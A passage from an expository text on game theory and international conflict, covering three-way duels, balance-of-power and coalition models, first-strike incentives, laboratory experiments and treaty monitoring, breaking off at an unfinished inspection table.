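This is the cleanest evidence that a few powerful members can keep order without formal authority, and that everyone is worse off without them. But it comes from one group, and the males were away only briefly. Flack and colleagues don't know whether the macaques would have found another way to keep order if the males had stayed away for months.

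Group size also matters. Any one macaque in a group of 84 belongs to only one in 42 of the possible pairs, so a powerful male is not involved in most quarrels. A, B and C form only three pairs, and A belongs to two of them, so it can police impartially only between B and C.

Not every kind of inequality helps keep the peace. Flack and colleagues built a simple model in which animals of very different strength fight each other less often but do more damage when they fight. As inequality grows from a low level, the average harm from conflict rises at first, and it falls only once a few animals are far stronger than the rest. Power seems to be more evenly spread among rhesus macaques, and observers report that high-ranking animals often make fights worse by intervening. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, a study of that species, cautions that policing may stabilise only societies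 in which a few animals hold far more power than the rest. But Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, propose that rhesus macaques have their own form of policing, in which an animal takes the side of an unrelated weaker one. A hegemon that always defended the victim would be doing much the same.

### What a dominant member needs

A hegemon needs a reason to keep the peace as well as the strength to do it. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees rarely police one another, and that this is probably not for lack of individuals with enough authority. They may not need to, because opponents usually settle their quarrels themselves. A dominant country likewise has to gain enough from order to make the trouble worthwhile. With an income of 240, A gained 24 from order that cost 20. If the cost rose to 25, A would stop paying,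 however easily it could defeat B and C. Wohlforth's fear that America would go home is also about willingness rather than strength.

B and C must also be able to trust A to restrain itself. This is a commitment problem, because A may promise today not to use its strength against them and find next year that it would gain by breaking the promise. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that leading states have eased such fears by tying themselves to institutions that give weaker members a say. That may be enough when tariffs are at stake, but if B's survival is at stake, B would be safer with a few missiles in a submarine that A can't find, since it would then depend less on A's good intentions.

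The same missiles would make A worse at keeping the peace. If B attacked C, A would have to consider what B might do to A's cities, and might hold back as C did when B attacked A. A therefore needs conventional forces strong enough to stop an attack on C, but must be unable to disarm B. It is hard to see how the three could arrange that deliberately or maintain it. Monteiro's account suggests that A would often fight to keep B from getting the submarine.

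The arrangement also depends on the other members not catching up. In the power-allocation game example, A had 10 units against a combined 7 for B and C. If C grew from 3 to 6, the two together would match A, and A would no longer be sure of its own safety. A can work this out while C is at 4, when A could still win a war easily.

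## The view that three or more rivals hold each other in check

Once C has grown enough that B and C together can match A, no country dominates the group. On the fifth view, that can make the group safer. Suppose that any two of the three countries could overpower the third. A would like to destroy B, but the war would leave A with fewer missiles, and C could then destroy A. A might instead invite C to join the attack. But C would then be left alone with A and, if A were the stronger of the two, would be its next victim. Neither worry arises when there are only two countries, because there is no third country to threaten the winner.

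This view requires less of C than an alliance does. C has made no promise to defend B and may dislike both its neighbours. C only has to look after itself, and A has to know that C will.

### The three-way duel

Game theorists study this situation as a "truel", a duel with three participants. Each participant can shoot at one opponent at a time or fire into the air. Each wants above all to survive, and then to have as few opponents as possible survive. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams surveyed these games in a 1997 article, *The Truel*.

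Suppose first that A, B and C never miss, fire in that order and have unlimited bullets. If A shoots B, C goes next and kills A. So A fires into the air, and B and C do the same for the same reason. Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, describe the result as a paradoxical stalemate in which everyone survives. In a duel between two perfect shots, by contrast, whoever fires first wins.

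The stalemate depends on the chance of another turn. Suppose that the survivors divide a prize equally when play stops, and that after each turn play continues with probability *q*. If A shoots B, A gets half the prize if play stops there and dies if play continues, so A's expected share is (1 − *q*)/2. If everyone holds fire, A gets a third. Shooting is therefore better only when *q* is below one third. Kilgour and Brams, quoted in *Truel in the Sun* (2020), similarly concluded that an indefinite number of rounds can stop players from trying to get the last shot, and that unlimited ammunition may help cooperation.

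This protection disappears when the players know which round is the last. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) proves that when three players who never miss know how many rounds they will play, at least one of them dies in every equilibrium. The proof also assumes that each player would rather see one opponent dead than the other.

In a single round, A, B and C fire in turn. C fires last, so it can shoot without fear of return fire. If C would shoot B, then B shoots C first, and A, expecting this, is in no danger and fires into the air. B also shoots C if it likes C less than A. But if B and C both like A less than they like each other, B can hold its fire and let C shoot A. A knows it will die whatever it does, so it shoots the opponent it likes less, and the other one kills it.

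The next table gives the number of survivors in equilibrium. The last column assumes that another round is always likely enough.

| How they fire | One round | Several rounds, with a known last one | No known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | 1 or 2 | 1 | All 3 possible |
| All at once | 0 or 1 | 0 | All 3 possible |

With several rounds, small details can decide who lives. Suppose that A likes B least, B likes C least and C likes A least. If they fire in turn, C is the only survivor when the number of rounds is even, and A is the only survivor when it is odd. In *Backward Induction is not Robust*, Kilgour and Brams use truels to show that reasoning backwards from the end of a game is fragile, because the answer changes with whether the number of rounds is odd or even and with any doubt about when play will stop.

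When all three fire at once, they can all die by shooting in a circle, A at B, B at C and C at A. None can save itself by changing its target. But the circle requires coordination, and Bossert and colleagues ask why players who could arrange it wouldn't agree to hold fire instead. If one broke that agreement by killing a rival in an early round, it would face a duel with the other survivor in the next, and both would die. Bossert and colleagues think it plausible that all three survive when they can talk, even though each still has a reason to shoot in the last round.

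Enforceable promises between two players, A and B, can endanger a third, C, if C can't shoot back. When the players fire in turn, A and B can agree that A will shoot C and that they will then spare each other. If they can hold each other to this, both prefer it to a truce among all three. When everyone fires at once, C may shoot A or B as it dies, so the two can't guarantee themselves anything better than the truce.

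The stalemate also depends on the bystander being a good shot. Suppose that A hits its target a third of the time, B two thirds of the time and C always, that they fire in that order, and that bullets are unlimited. B and C are each other's most dangerous opponents, so they shoot at each other. A does best by firing into the air until one of them is dead, because it then gets the first shot at the survivor. A wins 40 per cent of the time, B 38 per cent and C only 22 per cent. If A shot at C first, its chance of winning would fall to 31 per cent.

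B's 38 per cent is more than the third of the prize it would get from a truce, so B has a reason to start shooting, and A is too poor a shot to deter it. The best marksman is at a disadvantage in many truels, but not in all of them. For some firing orders and accuracies there is another equilibrium, in which the two better shots wait for the worst one to fire and the best shot usually wins.

Air University's *The Problem with Three* argues that the truel comes closest to modelling a three-player game and applies it to deterrence among several nuclear countries. The truel fits A, B and C only in part. A gunfighter can hit one opponent at a time, whereas a country with enough missiles might strike both its neighbours in the same hour, leaving no bystander. The gunfighters also want each other dead, and the peace of the truel depends partly on that hostility. If C would be content to share the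 sea with a victorious A, then A has nothing to fear from C after destroying B.

### Why attackers may have to spare their victim

A gunfighter who kills a rival is no better armed for the next fight, but a country that wins a war may take land, factories and people that make it stronger for the next one. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, asked whether a system of such countries is stable when they can't hold their allies to their agreements. He called a system stable if its members survive, even if they lose wars and territory.

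Suppose three countries share 100 units of resources, which also measure their military strength. A has 40, B has 35 and C has 25. A and B attack C together. C concentrates its forces against B, which leaves A free to seize what C can't defend. But if A gets more than 50 units, it will be able to defeat B and C combined. As A approaches that point, B has to stop fighting C and turn on A, and C will join B. A can foresee this, so it stops before B turns on it, and C survives as a smaller country.

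How much C keeps depends on how fast A can absorb territory and how long B and C need to redirect their forces. Wagner cares more about the general point that allies can't stop one another from exploiting the division of their victim, and that this helps the victim stay independent. He suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over Germany after the Second World War may be an example.

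Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that C might do better by giving way at once. If C hands A 10 units, A has 50, B has 35 and C has 15. A can't take any more without driving B and C into an alliance, and B and C aren't strong enough to defeat A. C loses 10 units, but that may be less than it would have lost in a war. Wagner replied that this works only if B can't respond before the transfer is complete. If B can make a counter-offer, B and C will prefer to join forces against A.

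Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five members can all be stable when one member's gain is another's loss. Contrary to much earlier writing on the balance of power, he also found a well-defined sense in which three is the most stable number. In each type of system, at least one distribution of power produces both stability and peace, and the more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal. A split of 50, 35 and 15 percent among three countries suggests why inequality can help. The country with exactly half the power is too strong for the others to beat, but it can't grow without uniting them against it.

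Wagner's most surprising conclusion is that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable. Suppose that A and B could sign a binding treaty to give A 10 of C's units and B the other 15. Each would end with 50, neither would have to fear the other taking more, and C would disappear. The lack of anyone to enforce promises, which Hobbes saw as the source of danger, keeps C alive in this example. Wagner criticised the political scientist William Riker's theory of coalitions for assuming that allies can enforce their agreements.

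Niou and Ordeshook examine two ways in which every member of such a system might survive. Under a balance of power, countries unite against whoever threatens to become too strong, while under collective security they unite against whoever attacks. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook 1990), the working-paper version of their article, compares the abstract world in which a balance of power protects everyone to the frictionless planes of physics.

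Even under ideal conditions, the balance doesn't protect a country that nobody needs as an ally. Suppose A has 40 units, B has 35, C has 20 and a fourth country, D, has 5. Any two of the first three have more than half the total, so each of them is a useful ally. D's 5 units never turn a losing side into a winning one. Niou, Ordeshook and Gregory Rose called such countries inessential in their 1989 book, also titled *The Balance of Power*. A could absorb D and still have only 45 units, so B and C would have little reason to stop it.

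On the inland sea, B saves C by changing sides before A has absorbed too much, which is possible when conquest takes months. If A's missiles can disarm C in an afternoon and reach B by evening, B may have no time to change sides. Wagner's argument therefore applies better to armies that occupy territory than to weapons that destroy without warning.

### Why three can hold together when two cannot

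In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out when the fear of being expelled next will hold a ruling group together. In their model, power rather than law decides who belongs to the group, and each person has a fixed amount of power. Those who rule divide the resources, with larger shares for the more powerful, and anyone they expel gets nothing.

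A coalition must pass two tests to rule. First, it needs enough power to beat any alternative, which under majority rule means more than half the power in the group. Second, it must be self-enforcing, which means that no smaller group within it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to expel the rest. Since the second test depends on whether smaller groups pass it, one has to start with the smallest groups and work up.

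A coalition of one has nobody left to expel. A coalition of two fails unless its members are exactly equal in power, because the stronger one has more than half the total and can expel the other. If a coalition has three members, A with 5 units of power, B with 4 and C with 3, the total is 12, so a winning group needs more than 6.

| Group | Power | Strong enough to expel the rest? | Would it then hold together? |
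|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5 | No | – |
| A and B | 9 | Yes | No, A would expel B |
| A and C | 8 | Yes | No, A would expel C |
| B and C | 7 | Yes | No, B would expel C |

B would like a larger share and could get one by helping A expel C. But A would then have 5 of the remaining 9 units and could expel B. In every possible pair, the weaker partner foresees that it would be expelled next and refuses, so all three stay. In the power-allocation game described earlier, every country was precarious with the same three numbers, but there all the countries were enemies and none looked ahead to what would follow an expulsion.

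If a fourth country, D, enters with 10 units, the total is 22 and a winning group needs more than 11. D has twice A's power but can't win alone. If it allies with one or two of the others, it will have more than half of that group's power and will expel its partners, since even A and B together have only 9. A, B and C have 12 units between them, enough to win without D, and they already know that they can hold together, so they expel D even though it is the strongest of the four.

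When several coalitions pass both tests, the one with the least total power rules, because its members get larger shares. Strength can therefore be a liability, as it was for the gunfighter who never missed, and D might save itself by giving some up. If it cut its power from 10 to 3.5, the weakest winning trio would be B, C and D, and they would expel A. Acemoglu and colleagues also built a step-by-step game of coalition formation and proved that its equilibria produce the same ruling groups, so the reasoning doesn't depend on the two tests alone.

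They predict from this that juntas, the small groups that often rule after a coup, should more often have three members than two. Under majority rule, two members will almost never have exactly equal power, so the stronger has a motive and the means to remove the other. Three members can restrain each other if none is more powerful than the other two combined.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, four countries of roughly equal power are less stable than three, because any three of them can expel the fourth and then hold together. Members' power never changes in this theory, so A, B and C can expel D without worrying about who takes its weapons. In Wagner's model, where groups of four and five can be stable, conquest adds to strength. If A captured more than 6 of D's 10 units, it would outweigh B and C together, so B and C would have good reason to leave D alone unless they could control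 how D's units were divided. Which theory applies to A, B and C depends on whether a victor would capture the loser's missiles and factories or destroy them.

### When the fear of being next fails

Small changes in power can reverse the outcome. If D has 11.9 units instead of 10, the other three still expel it because they have 12 together, but if D has 12.1, it expels them. A country in D's position therefore has an urgent reason to grow a little, and its neighbours have the same reason to act first. The original trio is less sensitive to small changes. A can grow from 5 to almost 7 before it outweighs B and C, which have 4 and 3, so a slightly inaccurate estimate of A's strength does less harm.

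Exact equality is dangerous for a different reason. If A, B and C have 4 units each, A and B can expel C, and neither will then have the majority needed to expel the other. With 4.1, 4 and 3.9 units, the original logic applies again and C is safe, even though it is now the weakest. No two countries are exactly equal, but the example shows that C is safe only if A could overpower B once C was gone.

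It also requires B to look far enough ahead. Suppose that shares are proportional to power, and that B gets a third of the total while all three stay and four ninths if it helps to expel C. If A turns on B a year later, B gains from joining the attack only if its discount factor is below 0.25, and almost any government is more patient than that. If A needs ten years to prepare, a discount factor below about 0.87 is enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, B would not join if it expected A to turn on it after ten years, but would if it expected fourteen. A slow betrayal is more dangerous to C than a quick one because B has longer to enjoy its larger share. A president who expects to leave office in four years may give no weight to a betrayal that would come after that.

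Misjudged strength can have the same effect. If A and B each believe they are the stronger, both will welcome the expulsion of C, and they will learn which of them was wrong only by fighting each other afterward. They may also expel C if they are unsure which of them is stronger. Suppose each thinks it has an even chance of winning that last fight and taking everything. To a country willing to gamble, that chance is worth half of everything, which is more than the five twelfths A gets from the group of three or the third B gets. But if the fight would destroy more than a sixth of what they are fighting over, A does better to keep the peace, and the plot against C fails without A.

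But a very destructive last war doesn't necessarily save C, because A and B might expel it and then not fight at all. Each would have a larger share than before, and each would fear the other too much to attack. The theory can represent this by requiring more than a bare majority to expel someone. With powers of 5, 4 and 3, the results are:

| Share of power needed to expel the rest | What happens |
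|---|---|
| More than 50% | All three stay |
| More than 60% | A and B expel C |
| More than 80% | All three stay |

If expelling a rival takes 60 per cent of the power, A and B can expel C, because together they have 75 per cent. A would then have only 56 per cent of the remaining power, too little to expel B, so B can safely join A against C. If it takes 80 per cent, no pair is strong enough to expel anyone.

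The idea that three nuclear rivals check each other has a serious problem, because a secure ability to retaliate protects A and B from one another as well as from C. In the earlier missile example, three equally armed countries needed 40 missiles each to deter one neighbour and 80 each to deter two attacking together. If each has 60 and A and B attack C, C is left with about 15, fewer than the 20 it needs to deter them. Once A and B have replaced the missiles they fired, they can deter each other, so neither has to fear being next. If each country had fewer than 40, C could still hope that A and B would be too afraid of each other to cooperate, and if each had more than 80, C could rely on its own missiles. Between those numbers, C may have neither protection.

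## What changes when one party can eliminate another for good

Repeated dealing restrains patient parties because an attack brings one gain now and a loss in every later year. But if A and B destroyed C, C could never retaliate. When an attacker can eliminate its victim for good, the attack can instead bring a loss now and a gain in every later year, which gives a patient party more reason to attack than an impatient one.

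Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that A and B share a resource worth 1 a year. Peace gives each of them half. A first strike costs the attacker 5, and it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole resource forever. If it fails, the attacker loses everything. Attacking therefore gives A an average of 0.6 a year instead of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 0.1 a year is worth 1 today, which is not worth paying 5 for. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 10, and A attacks. If *w* is the chance of winning, *c* the cost and δ the discount factor, attacking pays when

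(*w* − 1/2)/(1 − δ) > *c*

In the example, a government goes to war if its discount factor is above 0.98, meaning that it cares almost as much about the next period as about the present one. A government that thinks only about the next election would keep the peace.

Lasting damage can prevent this. If war permanently destroys a share *d* of the resource, attacking gives A an average of *w*(1 − *d*) a year. When *d* is at least 1 − 1/(2*w*), that is no more than the half A already has, so A keeps the peace however patient it is. This threshold is only one sixth when *w* is 0.6, and it rises to one half when the attacker is certain to win. Temporary damage doesn't have this effect because it only adds to the fixed loss of 5, and a sufficiently patient party will accept any fixed loss for a permanent gain.

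The example also treats elimination as no worse than having no income. If each country valued its continued existence at 0.25 a year or more, on top of its share of the resource, neither would attack at any discount factor.

### A war that patient countries cannot avoid

In *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (2023, revised 2025), Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens work out the consequences in a fuller model. Two countries contest a resource that renews itself every year. At the start of each year, both learn whether the winner of a war would be able to eliminate the loser. Each then buys guns, which last only a year, and sees the other's guns before deciding whether to settle. If both agree, they divide the resource in proportion to their guns. If either refuses, they fight. The war destroys part of that year's resource, and each country's chance of winning the rest equals its share of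 the guns. If elimination is possible that year, the winner can pay a fixed cost to eliminate the loser, and from then on it takes the whole resource without buying guns.

The model also assumes that diplomacy never fails, so the countries always reach the best outcome they can sustain. Wars in the model therefore never result from blunders or misunderstandings.

If no party can ever eliminate another, the usual result holds, and disarmed peace can last once the discount factor reaches two thirds, even if war destroys nothing. But Caro-Burnett and colleagues prove that if one party can sometimes eliminate another for good, neither armed nor disarmed peace can last as the discount factor approaches 1.

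Suppose the resource is worth 100 a year, a war destroys 20 of that year's 100, and eliminating the loser costs 80. In this model, a country that buys a single gun and attacks an unarmed neighbour is certain to win. It breaks even in the first year and collects 100 every year after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, attacking is worth 900 today, while disarmed peace is worth 500. Elimination would have to cost 480 to make the attack unprofitable, or 4,980 with a discount factor of 0.99.

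Since both countries can work this out, both arm when the opportunity comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, each buys 225 units of guns, compared with 20 in a war that can't eliminate anyone. The model doesn't limit what a country can spend, and the contested resource may be only part of its income. Each then expects to gain 225 from the war, less than half of what disarmed peace would have given it. To deter each other instead of fighting, very patient countries would need enormous arsenals and would have to buy them again each time elimination became possible.

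The same countries can cooperate in years when neither can eliminate the other, because a war would destroy part of the resource for no lasting gain. They may go decades without fighting or even arming, and an observer could mistake them for the patient cooperators of the folk theorem, but their peace ends the first time one of them can eliminate the other.

Less patient countries can sometimes avoid this war by arming only in the dangerous years, so that a surprise attack no longer succeeds easily. A sudden arms buildup may then be preventing a war. But even when such an armed peace is possible, it can be so expensive that both countries would do better to fight one war and let the winner disarm.

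### When the loser can come back

Caro-Burnett and colleagues also consider temporary elimination, where the loser has some chance each year of recovering and contesting the resource again. The next table applies their formulas to the same example, assuming that elimination becomes possible in one year out of ten and that a defeated country has a one-in-twenty chance of recovering each year. Each figure is the steady yearly income that a country would value as much as attacking an unarmed neighbour. Disarmed peace gives it 50, so attacking is better wherever the figure is above 50.

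| Discount factor | Elimination impossible | Loser returns after 20 years on average | Loser never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 44 | 57 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 68 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 21 | 35 | 99 |

Patience makes attacking less attractive when elimination is impossible and more attractive when it is permanent. When elimination is temporary, attacking becomes more attractive as patience increases, but only up to a point, after which it becomes less attractive. A country with a discount factor of 0.9 cares a lot about the next twenty years, when it would have the resource to itself, and less about what follows. A country with a discount factor of 0.99 also cares a lot about the wars it would have to fight after its rival returned.

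Countries of middling patience may therefore go through cycles. They live in peace until one can remove the other, and then they fight. The winner stays in control for years, until the loser recovers and the cycle starts again. Caro-Burnett and colleagues mention Napoleon, who lost his throne in 1814 and regained it the next year. Permanent elimination is harder to find among states. The closest example they give is the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945, but Japan had the world's second-largest economy within about 25 years. If even a defeat that severe wears off, very patient states could still keep the peace, but they would need to look beyond the decades of control a victory might bring.

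The result for permanent elimination may not hold if war does lasting damage. The model assumes that war destroys part of one year's resource and that the next year's arrives undamaged. If a missile war instead poisoned the inland sea for generations, a more patient country would give more weight to that loss as well as to the prize. Enough lasting damage would make attacking unprofitable at any discount factor.

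The model also has only two countries and, as Caro-Burnett and colleagues acknowledge, ignores coalitions. A third country can remove the incentive to attack. Suppose that in the first illustration A, B and C each get a third of the resource. If A attacks B with a 60 per cent chance of taking B's third, it can expect an average of 0.4 a year instead of 0.33, so a patient A is still tempted. But if C has at least a one-in-six chance of destroying A after A wins, A gains nothing on average by attacking, whatever its discount factor. C can punish an attack on B even when B can't, provided that A's first strike doesn't disarm C too.

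### Testing whether a longer future leads to more fighting

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the reversal in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. They paired 72 people to play for 100 points a round. In the first round, everyone had to pay 30 points for arms, which the instructions described in neutral words. Each player then chose to "split" or "flip". If both split, each got 50 points minus the 30 for arms, in this and every later round. If either flipped, the computer picked a winner at random. Flipping destroyed 30 of the first round's points. The winner took the remaining 70, plus all 100 in any later rounds without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing more.

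The pair loses 30 points once from a flip but saves 60 points of arms spending in every later round, so a flip is the better choice when the chance of another round is above one third. The experiment used chances of 0, 50 and 75 per cent, the same as in Dal Bó's earlier experiment, where a higher chance of another round made people more cooperative.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Players who chose to flip | Pairs that settled |
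|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Settlements were much rarer than choices to split because a single player could start a conflict. The difference between the last two rows in the share who flipped could easily be random variation, so the evidence for the reversal comes mainly from comparing the one-round game with the games that might continue. Just over half the players flipped more often at both of the higher chances of another round than in the one-round game.

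The result is good evidence that people respond to these incentives, but weaker evidence about whether real rivals face them. The players could not agree to disarm, a loser gave up only some points, and the damage from fighting was fixed. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on this experiment, argues that cooperation becomes more likely if damage increases with the amount of arms, which is more realistic. War between heavily armed countries would then be less attractive than it is in a model with fixed damage.

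### The race to shoot first

In these models and this experiment, the losses from fighting can restrain parties that don't care much about the future. Brams and Kilgour (2007), in *The Instability of Power Sharing*, consider the case where an attempt at elimination carries no penalty. Two players agree to divide some assets, and either may then fire at the other. A player that eliminates its partner takes all the assets. If both survive, they keep their agreed shares.

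Suppose A and B have equal shares, and that A's shots succeed 10 per cent of the time and B's 20 per cent. If A fires first and B fires back whenever it survives, A can expect a share of 0.46, which is less than the half it already has, so A would rather keep the agreement. But B can expect 0.56 by firing first, so B wants to shoot. A can foresee this, and it can expect only 0.44 if it waits for B to fire. A therefore does better by shooting before B does, and the two race to fire first.

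The same thing happens for any division of the assets and any accuracy short of perfect. When the players fire in turn, at most one of them is eliminated and no assets are lost, so their expected shares add up to the whole. If A would gain nothing by firing first, then B would lose nothing by firing second, and because B does better firing first than second, B would gain by firing first. So at least one of them always wants to shoot, and the other then wants to shoot first.

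Brams and Kilgour's second model lets the players fire again in every period, and the assets bring an income each period for as long as a player survives. The conditions for holding fire in this model are unchanged. Patience doesn't affect the choice because shooting brings no one-off loss to weigh against the later gains.

Their third model adds damage. Whenever the players exchange shots and both survive, the assets left for them to share shrink. The next table gives the highest accuracy at which two equally accurate players with equal shares will both hold fire.

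| Assets destroyed by each exchange | Discount factor of 0.5 | Discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 40% |
| 90% | 40% | 47% |

Patience now helps keep the peace, because the damage lasts and a patient player cares more about it. But no amount of damage or patience restrains a player whose accuracy is above 50 per cent. In this model, a player that eliminates its partner with the first shot takes the assets undamaged. The model is therefore too pessimistic for weapons that would also harm the winner, but about right for any weapon that could remove a government and leave its factories standing.

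Equal shares of the assets are the safest arrangement overall. A player holds fire only if its accuracy is lower than its share. A player with a tenth of the assets has so little to lose that it will shoot if it has even a one-in-ten chance of success.

Brams and Kilgour apply the damage model to the arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries signed these agreements as their missiles were becoming more accurate, when the model might suggest a race to shoot first. To explain the agreements, Brams and Kilgour point to growing awareness of how much damage a nuclear war would do, better satellites for checking on treaties, and submarines that could survive a first strike. In the model's terms, the submarines mattered because they kept each side's chance of eliminating the other low, however accurate its missiles were.

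### When duellists hold their fire

Brams and Kilgour looked for equilibria in which each player's choice depends only on its present situation. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Duel with Terminal Payoffs* (Kehagias, 2023) also lets players respond to what has happened before. In each turn, two players decide at the same time whether to shoot. A player gains by killing the other and loses by dying. If neither ever dies, both get nothing.

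If the players ignore the past, the only equilibrium is for both to shoot in every turn. But both can hold fire forever if each follows grim trigger, shooting in every turn after the other has shot once. Tit for tat works too, under the same condition, which is that dying costs a player enough compared with what it gains by killing. For two equally accurate players, the necessary ratio depends on how often they hit:

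| Accuracy | Dying must cost more than this many times the gain from killing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.45 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10.9 |

A player can retaliate only if the first shot misses, so more accurate players need a greater fear of death to hold back from shooting. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the fear required grows without limit.

This result is consistent with the race to shoot first. When two players share assets equally, each has half to win and half to lose, so the ratio of possible loss to possible gain is 1, which is too low for peace at any accuracy. If the shares are unequal, the player with more has a higher ratio, but the other's is lower by the same factor, so they can't both be high enough. Memory of past actions is therefore not enough for peace in these duels, and elimination must also take more from the loser than it gives to the winner. That is probably true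 of most countries, whose people would lose far more by dying than their neighbours would gain by taking their land, but it is less obviously true of two factions competing for control of the same government.

Sometimes the only gain from killing a rival is safety. *On the Nash equilibria of a simple discounted duel* (Kehagias 2024) models a duel in which a player gets one point for every turn it survives and nothing for killing the other. Never shooting is an equilibrium at every discount factor, even without any threat to retaliate, because a player gains nothing by killing an opponent who never shoots. But always shooting is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, because if one player always shoots, the other lives longer by killing it. As in the stag hunt, both players may shoot only because each fears the other will.

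Even when a party can eliminate its rival, patience is therefore dangerous only if the party has a further reason to attack, such as wanting what the rival has, wanting to stop paying for arms, or fearing that the rival will strike first.

### Striking out of fear

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a laboratory game to study the fear of being struck first. Two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all its earnings, can earn very little from then on, and cannot strike back. The attacker gains no money by striking, only protection from a later attack.

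Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to try to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no sign of spite itself, but players greatly feared it in others. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that this fear led up to 80 per cent of players to strike. Mutual trust could make players much less hostile. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a similar game with 176 participants, in which fear also led to attacks and spite did not. The participants were divided into groups, and they attacked members of their own group as often as members of another.

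These findings are discouraging for A, B and C, because they suggest that even parties that want nothing from each other may attack when a single strike can ruin the victim. But players in the original game have no second-strike capability, so whoever strikes first is safe from the retaliation that might otherwise have deterred frightened players.

Abbink and colleagues added a form of retaliation in a later version. In each of twelve rounds, players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. In any of those rounds, or in a thirteenth, a player could pay 1.50 to strike. A strike ruined whichever player had fewer rockets. If both had the same number, it ruined both, so equally armed players were like two countries that can each retaliate. Purely selfish players would never buy rockets or strike, because both cost money and bring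 nothing in return.

Strikes became much more common when one player started with an extra half-rocket, so that the two could never have equal numbers. Strikes were less common when the players depended on bargaining with each other for their earnings, although this did not necessarily make the arms race cheaper.

Players also struck much less often when they couldn't see how many rockets the other had, though they didn't spend significantly less on rockets. A player who was ahead couldn't be sure of it, and striking while behind meant ruin. This creates a problem for A, B and C if their missiles are vulnerable. Each must be able to count the others' missiles to enforce a limit, but a country could also learn from an accurate count that it is strong enough to strike safely.

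## Whether cheating is detected in time and remembered

A threat to retaliate restrains a country only if it expects its rivals to find out what it has done. Grim trigger assumes that A learns of B's breach before the next year begins. That is a fair assumption for a missile attack, but B could also break the treaty by storing extra missiles in an old mine, and A might not hear of them for years.

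### The cost of finding out late

Suppose B starts cheating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and A discovers it after *k* years. B earns the temptation payoff *T* in each of those years, and after that both countries earn the punishment payoff *P* for ever. With a discount factor of δ, cheating is worth

(*T*(1 − δ^*k*) + *P*δ^*k*)/(1 − δ)

Keeping the peace is still worth *R*/(1 − δ), so B does at least as well by keeping it when

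δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If A finds out after one year, this is the same threshold as before. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the discount factor that B needs rises quickly with the delay:

| Years before A finds out | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the treaty if discovery took six years, but not if it took seven.

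Cheating is easier to deter if B can't predict when A will discover it. If A has a one-in-nine chance of discovering the cheating each year, B can expect to cheat for nine years, yet a discount factor of 0.9 is just enough to deter B. Because B values later points less, it loses more from the chance of being caught early than it gains from the chance of being caught late.

The formula assumes that cheating brings the same reward every year, but hidden missiles may bring B almost nothing until it has enough of them to disarm A. In the earlier missile example, B needed 45 missiles to do that, and the treaty allowed 15. If B starts with 15 and secretly adds five a year, it will have 45 after six years. Discovery in the seventh year would then be too late, however much B cares about the future.

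### When bad luck looks like cheating

Parties that can't read each other's minds or code have to judge by outward signs, which can mislead. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter asked how a cartel holds together when its members see only the market price, not each other's sales. A low price might mean that a member has secretly sold more than its share, or just that customers bought less that month.

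In Green and Porter's model, the firms compete hard for a set period whenever the price falls below a trigger, and then go back to restraint. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so each price war punishes firms that haven't cheated. They have to carry out the punishment anyway, because if they excused low prices, cheating would become profitable.

The same reasoning applies to a treaty. Suppose A and B rely on a monitoring station that has a 60 per cent chance of raising an alarm in any year when one of them cheats, but sometimes raises false alarms. After any alarm, both attack for a fixed number of years and then return to peace. The next table uses the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9.

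| Chance of a false alarm each year | Shortest punishment that deters cheating | Value of the arrangement, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 years | 2.9 |
| 10% | 4 years | 2.5 |
| 20% | 8 years | 2.0 |
| 30% | None is long enough | – |

With a 10 per cent chance of false alarms, the two countries spend about four years in every fourteen attacking each other, although neither has ever cheated. With these payoffs, punishment can deter cheating only if the alarm is more than twice as likely to sound for a cheat as for an honest country, however patient the two sides are.

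If an alarm also shows who cheated, the penalty can be less wasteful. If the evidence points to B, B could pay A and C. A mistake would then be unfair to B, but the group as a whole would lose little. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this idea in 1994 to extend the folk theorem to players who see only noisy evidence of what the others do. The payment gives A and C a reason to fake an alarm, so neither should run the station.

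### Why some cheating survives inspection

A can check for cheating itself, but inspections cost money. Melvin Dresher wrote an early mathematical analysis of arms control inspections in 1962. A simple version with invented numbers shows the main difficulty. A's points come first in each pair.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
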